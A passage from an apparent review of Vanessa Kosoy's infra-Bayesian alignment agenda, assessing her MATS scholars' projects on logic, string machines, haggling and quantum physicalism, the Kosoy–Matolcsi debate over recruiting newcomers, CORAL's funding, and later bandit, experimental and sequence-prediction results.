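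The first-order version can still describe POMDPs with Knightian uncertainty. One of the post's examples has two states, one action and an observation that never changes. Each step is supposed to swap the states, but the agent only knows that this happens with a probability of at least, say, 0.9. Call the state that the world would be in if every swap had worked the expected state. The chance of being in it is somewhere in

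$$[0.9,\,1],\qquad [0.81,\,1],\qquad [0.729,\,1]$$

after one, two and three steps. For the lower limit, Murphy makes the swap fail a tenth of the time when the world is in the expected state, and makes it work every time when the world is in the other one, so that an error never corrects itself. After seven steps the lower limit is below one half. If the probability were exactly 0.9 every time, errors would sometimes cancel out, and the chance would go 0.9, 0.82, 0.756 and eventually settle at one half. The agent with Knightian uncertainty ends up knowing almost nothing about the current state, which is right, since it has learned nothing from its observations.

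The logic describes this concisely by using "or" to join a swap that works with probability 0.9 and a swap that always works. Mixtures of the two cover every probability in between.

The project didn't produce a finished prior. A description in the logic may fit several POMDPs, and the scholars suggest either excluding such descriptions or combining everything that fits into one larger belief. They also mention that one could avoid the logic by using programs that consult an unknown source of answers. Each program would stand for all the behaviours it could produce with any source, along with mixtures of those behaviours, and its length would measure its complexity. An infra-Bayesian version of AIXI therefore doesn't depend on solving the higher-order problem, although the logic might have been a more natural way to build one.

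### Counting states and string machines

A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time, moving between finitely many states. Many learning algorithms represent the environment as a finite automaton or something similar, and their running time grows with the number of states. Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, argue that the number of states can be a large overestimate of an environment's complexity.

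Suppose an automaton has to check that each of 30 symbols occurs an even number of times. Checking one symbol takes two states, so a single automaton that checks all of them needs $2^{30}$ states, over a billion. The task can also be described in a sentence or stored as 30 two-state automata, but an algorithm that has to deal with every state separately can't take advantage of this. An established theory explains how to break finite automata into smaller parts, but it doesn't extend to more powerful machines.

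Kosoy had proposed string machines in March 2023 as a more general way to compose such parts. They are built from transducers, which are automata that read an input and write an output. The inputs and outputs can be ordinary strings or morphisms, the arrows of a category, and these morphisms include string machines themselves. One transducer can therefore build another machine, and a component called a meta-vertex can run it.

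The forum version of *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, which credits MATS 5.0 and Kosoy's mentorship, explains that there was no way to bound a machine's running time independently of how the machine was represented, and that the output could be exponentially longer than the input. Çataltepe's project addressed this by adding a notion of size. In a "filtered" category, every morphism has a whole-number degree, and the degree of a composition is at most the sum of the degrees of its parts. A filtered transducer has to respect these degrees, which limits how much it can write for each piece of input.

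A transducer has one main input, which it reads, and may have others, which it can only copy into its output. If it has finitely many final states and every copy counts towards the size of the output, then Çataltepe and Kosoy prove that

$$\deg(\text{output})\le a\,\deg(\text{main input})+b\,\max_i\deg(\text{other input}_i)+c,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend on the transducer but not on what it receives. It follows that in any fixed machine made of such transducers, without a meta-vertex, the total amount that they have to read grows at most linearly with the input. One gets a bound on running time by adding an assumption about how long each transducer takes to process what it reads.

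This doesn't help if the number of transducers also grows. Twenty in a row that each double the length of their input would make it over a million times longer. Çataltepe and Kosoy therefore prove that the total size stays polynomial in the number $N$ of transducers if each one multiplies the size by at most a fixed factor, the amounts they add grow polynomially, and only about $\log N$ of them multiply at all. In a chain of 1,000, for example, ten doublings increase the size by a factor of about 1,000, which is acceptable, but 1,000 doublings would increase it by a factor of $2^{1000}$. The condition matters most for machines that build other machines, because the length of the chain may then depend on the input.

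They also asked what string machines can recognise. They conjecture that, without a meta-vertex, finite-state string machines recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that an ordinary finite automaton can recognise. Their proof sketch ends with a "hope" that the memory required stays bounded. It would be enough to show that a single finite-state transducer can always replace two run in sequence, but they didn't prove that either.

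A meta-vertex adds power because it lets a string machine recognise palindromes. A finite automaton can't do this for words of unlimited length, since it would have to store the first half. The string machine reads the word and builds a small checker for each letter, putting each new one in front of the others. It then runs the checkers in order on the same word. Each checker removes the first remaining letter if it matches and reports a failure if it doesn't. For "level", the checkers test for l, e, v, e and l, and no letters are left at the end. For "lever", the first checker tests for r, but the first letter is l, so it rejects the word.

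Çataltepe and Kosoy left open how much power the meta-vertex adds, though they suspected that the languages are a subset of the context-free ones, a standard class that includes the palindromes. They also had no satisfactory measure of description length that accounted for running time, and hadn't extended the time bounds to probabilistic machines. That extension matters for the agenda because realistic hypotheses about the world usually involve probabilities.

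The project got further than the one on logic because Çataltepe could restrict the problem to deterministic finite-state machines and still have something interesting to prove. The results are elementary, as noted in the abstract, and don't yet provide a learning algorithm that benefits from the shorter descriptions.

### Haggling, and the missing paper

The preface to *Infra-Bayesian haggling* also credits a MATS scholarship. The post expands a draft by Kosoy about agents that play the same game repeatedly. Realizability fails when opponents model each other, so repeated games are a natural place to try infra-Bayesianism.

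Each agent picks the most promising hypothesis that its experience hasn't refuted, follows the best policy for it, and switches to another when an observation contradicts it. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players do better if they cooperate than if they both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates. Both agents therefore start by defecting, hoping to exploit the other. When they see that the other has defected too, they gradually try less ambitious hypotheses until their demands are compatible.

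*Infra-Bayesian haggling* proves that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, the agent's long-run payoff is at least what that hypothesis guarantees. The proof covers only hypotheses that specify what can happen without assigning probabilities, and that let the agent return to the starting state. The post's more interesting claim, that two such agents usually reach a result neither can improve on without making the other worse off, remains a conjecture. It is supported by an informal argument that the agents will probably happen to try compatible hypotheses at the same time before they run out of hypotheses. In a later review of the post, Kosoy wrote that the ideas were new as far as she knew and might be key to understanding multiple agents, but that "the jury is still very much out".

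In October 2023, Kosoy linked to three examples of her scholars' work and added that the work she found most impressive from the first cohort was still unpublished. It may have been published since. A plausible candidate is *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, published in 2024. It thanks Kosoy for mentorship and several of the core ideas, but it doesn't mention MATS, and she doesn't identify it as the unpublished work, so it shouldn't count as an output of the stream without further evidence.

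The quantum post applies the bridge transform to a simple agent that makes measurements and records them. Quantum mechanics gives probabilities for the results of each measurement but no joint probabilities for measurements that can't be made together, so the post treats the joint distribution as Knightian uncertainty. Several copies of the agent with different records can then exist at once, as in the many-worlds interpretation, though not every possible copy exists. The probabilities can differ from the textbook ones, but the post proves that they stay close for events that are very likely or very unlikely. Kosoy hadn't been sure that the approach would work at all. She called the work a "milestone result" but said that someone still needs to check it for the non-monotonic version of physicalism.

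## Judging whether the training advanced the agenda

### Should newcomers join?

When Kosoy advertised a new mentorship programme in February 2025, she called the agenda "our last best chance" of solving the technical side of alignment. She argued that successful governance would only buy time, which somebody would still have to use. She considers some other agendas useful, but mostly to the extent that they combine with hers. Because her agenda has many "shovel-ready" problems and too few people, she thinks joining it is probably the most important thing a suitable mathematician can do.

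Matolcsi had come to nearly the opposite conclusion in 2023, towards the end of three and a half months in the stream. Matolcsi, whose background was in pure mathematics, had applied because the agenda seemed closest to that background, and had met other mathematicians who applied for the same reason. In retrospect, this seemed to Matolcsi like choosing a problem to fit the skills one already has. Matolcsi didn't extend the criticism to Kosoy, who chose the mathematics because she believes it is the best route to alignment.

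Kosoy and Matolcsi disagree partly about how much we can learn about real agents from a theory of ideal ones. Matolcsi explains the hope with chess. Nobody can predict Kasparov's moves from his neurons, but one can prove that perfect play never loses to a four-move checkmate, and expect Kasparov to be close enough to perfect to avoid it too. Matolcsi doubts that the first dangerous AIs will be that close to any ideal, and compares them to Napoleon. He had goals and sometimes changed his mind when he saw new evidence, but a better theory of rational choice wouldn't have helped the British generals predict his movements. Kosoy's guess, as Matolcsi reports it, is that we can still learn about real systems by treating them as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. The chess example doesn't settle the disagreement, because we can learn something about Kasparov from studying perfect play, but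 very little about a beginner. The theory's usefulness therefore depends a lot on how capable AI is when people first need the predictions.

They also disagreed about how much the theory had achieved. Matolcsi found plenty of definitions and conjectures, but very few desirable properties that anyone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. Matolcsi added that this was unsurprising, because the problems are hard and basically two people had worked on them for a few years. In a later discussion, Matolcsi distinguished "internal" results, which are about the theory's own objects, from "external" ones, which answer a question that people were already asking. For example, complex analysis became important partly because mathematicians could use it to prove the prime number theorem. Matolcsi counted the work on Newcomb's problem as external, but not the theorems about bandits.

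Kosoy replied that the distinction depends on the original problem. If the problem is to find a mathematical theory of agents, infra-Bayesianism is meant to be part of the answer, not an outside tool. The bandit theorems are toy models, but they may be steps towards stronger regret bounds, and she can imagine a bound so strong that only an algorithm close to general intelligence could satisfy it. She is comfortable with the programme having no practical applications for a long time. This is a fair defence of patience, but it doesn't help an outsider judge whether the programme is progressing slowly or has stalled.

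Matolcsi advised newcomers to pick a problem about agents that are part of their own world, try to solve it their own way, and only then study infra-Bayesianism. Matolcsi expected most to fail but to understand the theory's motivation better, and thought a few might find a framework in which progress is easier. Someone interested specifically in non-realizability could spend less time working alone, because Matolcsi thought infra-Bayesianism might have insights there. Matolcsi called infra-Bayesian physicalism basically a failed framework because of the monotonicity principle.

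According to Matolcsi, Kosoy agreed that there was no strong evidence yet that her framework would be especially fruitful, and said she would be happy if someone found a better one. So they mostly disagree about what a newcomer should do without that evidence. Matolcsi's advice seems easiest to follow before applying, because scholars who spend the first month of a short fellowship on their own framework lose much of the benefit of Kosoy's mentorship.

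### Where the scholars went

One scholar from the first cohort took a long-term position working on the agenda, but there is no public record of who. A plausible candidate is Yegreg, a forum user who posted *Infra-Bayesian Logic*, the later article on quantum mechanics, and a piece from a SERI MATS research sprint. In early 2025 Yegreg was helping to run an online course in learning theory and recommended Kosoy's planned mentorship programme to people who wanted to study further. Yegreg was therefore still involved in the subject about two years after the first cohort, though this doesn't show that anyone was paying for the work.

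Matolcsi planned to look into other approaches. Çataltepe worked with Kosoy long enough to turn the string-machine project into a paper. The careers of the other scholars are undocumented and their number is unknown, so we can't calculate what share stayed. Even one lasting recruit is more than Kosoy's earlier attempt at mentoring produced, since all three people dropped out.

### Places and money

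Kosoy planned the 2025 programme for two to four people, from the end of May to the end of August, but cancelled it for lack of funding. Participants would have received a stipend and worked mostly online, with a two-week workshop in Israel or Europe. The best of them would have become leading candidates for grants or jobs that she hoped to create.

Kosoy commented under the advertisement that interest had been "modest" and asked what had put people off. One person had postponed the decision until after the online course because the timing made the two seem connected. So there may have been fewer suitable applicants than she implied when arguing for recruiting, even if money was the immediate obstacle.

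In January 2026 Kosoy invited people to work with her through the summer fellowship of PIBBSS, a separate organisation. She said exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship at CORAL, if it had the funds. She still linked to the same five projects by her MATS scholars as examples of suitable projects.

CORAL is small. *Mathematical theory of bounded learning agents*, Kosoy's undated request on the funding site Manifund, asked for money to employ a third researcher for about a year, but raised nothing. The team was then Kosoy and Appel, and they had spent about $400,000 in the past year. That money came from ARIA (a British government research agency), a donor lottery, MIRI, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, with some of the grants going to Kosoy personally. She warned that CORAL might not find anyone suitable, or might hire someone who turned out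 not to be skilled enough. A training stream could reduce both risks, but a scholar who wants to continue afterwards still needs a salary.

CORAL later gained a third named affiliate. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives CORAL as Vinayak Pathak's affiliation and acknowledges support from ARIA and the funder Coefficient Giving. In February 2025, Pathak had asked to see the project list before spending time on the application test. Nothing on record connects that question with the later collaboration, so the cancelled programme can't be credited with recruiting Pathak. Pathak also didn't need basic training, since ML Anthology's *Pathak, Vinayak* lists six papers from 2020 onwards, several of them on the theory of learning when an adversary tampers with the inputs.

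### What the theory has gained

At the end of the 2023 review, Matolcsi hoped that someone would check in a year or two whether the agenda had more satisfying results, better performance guarantees, and an alternative to physicalism that does without the monotonicity principle. Of these, the performance guarantees have improved most. The alternative to physicalism now exists, though it may make learning harder.

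Much of this progress concerns bandits in which each hypothesis assigns every action, or "arm", a credal set of possible outcomes. In each round the learner picks an arm $x_t$, an adversary picks a distribution from the true hypothesis's credal set $h^*(x_t)$, and the learner sees an outcome $y_t$ and gets a reward $r(x_t,y_t)$. The regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T=TV^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(x_t,y_t)\right],\qquad V^*=\max_x\min_{P\in h^*(x)}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[r(x,y)],$$

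so the learner competes with the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, which a machine-learning journal published the next year, proved that for a large class of such problems the best achievable regret grows like $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, that is 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so the loss per round falls from 1% to 0.1%. The class includes ordinary linear bandits, where the expected reward is a linear function of the arm.

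Kosoy wrote this paper alone. She was already calling it upcoming when she answered a critic under Matolcsi's review, so it probably didn't depend on the stream. She thanks Felix Harder for solving a related technical question, but the acknowledgement doesn't mention MATS.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extended a very general existing theory of bandits and reinforcement learning to credal sets. Its upper and lower bounds don't quite match, but they are close enough to determine when a learner can keep its regret below $T$ raised to some power less than one, such as $T^{0.9}$. The paper also improved on the best known regret bounds in two special cases, linear bandits and reinforcement learning with a finite table of states. Its algorithm forms beliefs in a way that resembles Garrabrant induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproven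 mathematical statements. Kosoy took this as a sign that the two theories are on the right path. Appel and Kosoy were CORAL's two founding researchers, and neither was a scholar in the stream.

None of this showed that a computer could learn in a reasonable time. Kosoy and Pathak proved that it can in one special case, where the arms and outcomes are both points in a ball, and unknown linear equations relate each arm to its possible average outcomes. Their first algorithm keeps an ellipsoid as a rough estimate of which averages are possible. It picks the arm with the best worst case under that estimate and plays it $n$ times. If the average outcome falls outside the ellipsoid, it enlarges the ellipsoid to include that outcome.

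This can happen only about $\log n$ times, because every enlargement increases the volume by at least a constant factor. Such a block of $n$ rounds may cost up to about $n$ in regret, but any other block costs only about $\sqrt n$. There are about $T/n$ blocks in all, so the total is roughly

$$n\log n+\frac{T}{n}\sqrt n=n\log n+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}.$$

Choosing $n=T^{2/3}$ makes the two terms about equal and gives a regret of about $T^{2/3}$, or 10,000 over a million rounds. A second algorithm reduces this to about $\sqrt T$, or 1,000. It checks its evidence after every round and ends a block early if the outcomes are far from its predictions.

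Small changes make the problem NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm almost certainly doesn't exist. Replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle) is enough, as is replacing the ball of arms with a general polytope. In both cases, finding the best arm is hard even when one knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also constructed a problem where finding the best arm is easy but learning is still hard. They call their work a small step towards efficient learning without realizability.

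The authors proved the hardness results and the $T^{2/3}$ bound mostly by themselves, and OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved the bound to $\sqrt T$. Models also drafted the proofs in the appendix, which the authors revised over many rounds. Kosoy wanted more people to work on well-posed problems, and improving a bound when the definitions and a first proof already exist is close to that kind of problem. If models can now do such work, the agenda may need fewer additional people to solve well-posed problems and more who can choose the right definitions.

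Matolcsi's main worry about the guarantees still applies to these bounds, because they measure the learner against $V^*$, the worst case of the true hypothesis. An agent that has already done better than that through luck can still keep touching the hot stove. The improvements are in how quickly a learner reaches the guaranteed level and, in one case, how much computation it needs.

*Ambiguous Online Learning* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the same idea of a partial hypothesis to predicting labels. Each hypothesis allows a set of labels for every input, and the learner may name several labels. It makes a mistake if the actual label isn't among them, or if it names one that the true hypothesis rules out. Up to logarithmic factors, the best possible number of mistakes in $N$ rounds either stays bounded, grows like $\sqrt N$ or grows like $N$, depending on the set of hypotheses. In the classical problem,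 a learner with 1,024 hypotheses, one of them true, never needs to make more than ten mistakes, because it can follow the majority and discard at least half of the remaining hypotheses after each error. In the ambiguous problem, the number of hypotheses doesn't limit the corresponding measure of difficulty in this way. A leading learning-theory conference accepted the paper in 2026, but the paper has no apparent connection with the stream.

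### The first experiments

Fifteen people outside CORAL built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) tested it on a game with two arms. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a "risky" world, the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent has Knightian uncertainty about whether the world is risky, whereas a Bayesian agent has to start with a probability that it is.

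| Actual chance of a risky world | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does much better than a Bayesian with a badly wrong prior, but no better than one with the right prior. In mostly safe worlds, its median regret is 39.6, which is 99 times the Bayesian's. Each choice of the worse arm in a safe world adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 amounts to 99 bad choices. One would expect this from an agent that prepares for the worst, so the experiment supports infra-Bayesianism only where a wrong prior is a serious danger.

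Aryal and colleagues also ran Newcomb's problem with $10 in the closed box and $1 in the open one. Their agent follows the best policy, taking only the closed box if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. But they gave the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, and the result doesn't test Kosoy's claim that an infra-Bayesian learner succeeds in repeated games of this kind. They acknowledge that the agent's regret still grows linearly, so the loss per round doesn't shrink as it does in the bandit theorems.

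The team formed under Paul Rapoport in a stream of SPAR, a different mentoring programme. They cite Kosoy, Appel and Gelb's introductions, but none of the documented MATS projects. It is unclear whether Gelb was a MATS scholar. The experiment is evidence that newcomers can now learn enough of the theory to use it without Kosoy's supervision, which was hard to imagine when Matolcsi was struggling with toy calculations.

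### Prediction, and the link with string machines

Kosoy's 2026 papers on sequence prediction come closest to a scholar's project. Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so in *Stringological sequence prediction I* (2026) Kosoy looks for predictors that run fast and still make provably few mistakes on sequences with a simple structure. One of her measures of complexity is the size of the smallest *straight-line program*, a list of rules that each join two shorter pieces into a longer one.

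The Thue–Morse sequence begins 0110100110010110, and each step doubles its length by adding a copy with all the zeros and ones exchanged. If $A_j$ is the beginning of the sequence after $j$ steps and $B_j$ is its opposite, then

$$A_{j+1}=A_jB_j,\qquad B_{j+1}=B_jA_j.$$

About 40 rules therefore produce the first $2^{20}$ (over a million) symbols. Kosoy's algorithm makes at most a constant times $m\log n$ mistakes, where $m$ is the size of the program and $n$ is the length of the sequence, and its memory use grows at the same rate. In this example, $m\log n$ is about 800. The algorithm uses LZ77, a compression method from the 1970s, and Kosoy knew of no earlier work that had used it for prediction.

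*Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, 2026) covers more sequences by describing them with equations between regularly spaced symbols. Kosoy's predictor again makes about $m\log n$ mistakes and runs in polynomial time, but she has no useful bound on its memory. She planned to get one by weakening the measure, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026) studies this trade-off between efficiency and expressive power.

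Matolcsi noted in his review that AIXI's prior is uncomputable and that work on infra-Bayesianism had not yet tried to address this. These papers begin to address it with measures of simplicity that a fast predictor can use, but they cover only the prediction of individual sequences, without actions or credal sets. They also supply a learning algorithm that benefits from a short description built out of parts, which Çataltepe's project on string machines lacked. The two lines of work seem to share an aim, but there is no sign that one grew out of the other. Kosoy starts from straight-line programs and the existing study of algorithms on strings, and her discussion of related work in the first paper doesn't mention string machines.

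The string-machine paper is still the clearest example of a scholar adding to the agenda's formal literature. The other documented projects were forum posts, mostly on parts of the theory that the later papers don't develop, such as the logic of beliefs and the physicalist account of quantum mechanics. Haggling may be the most likely to lead to further work, because Kosoy lists the problem of multiple agents as one of CORAL's three main areas of work in her funding request.
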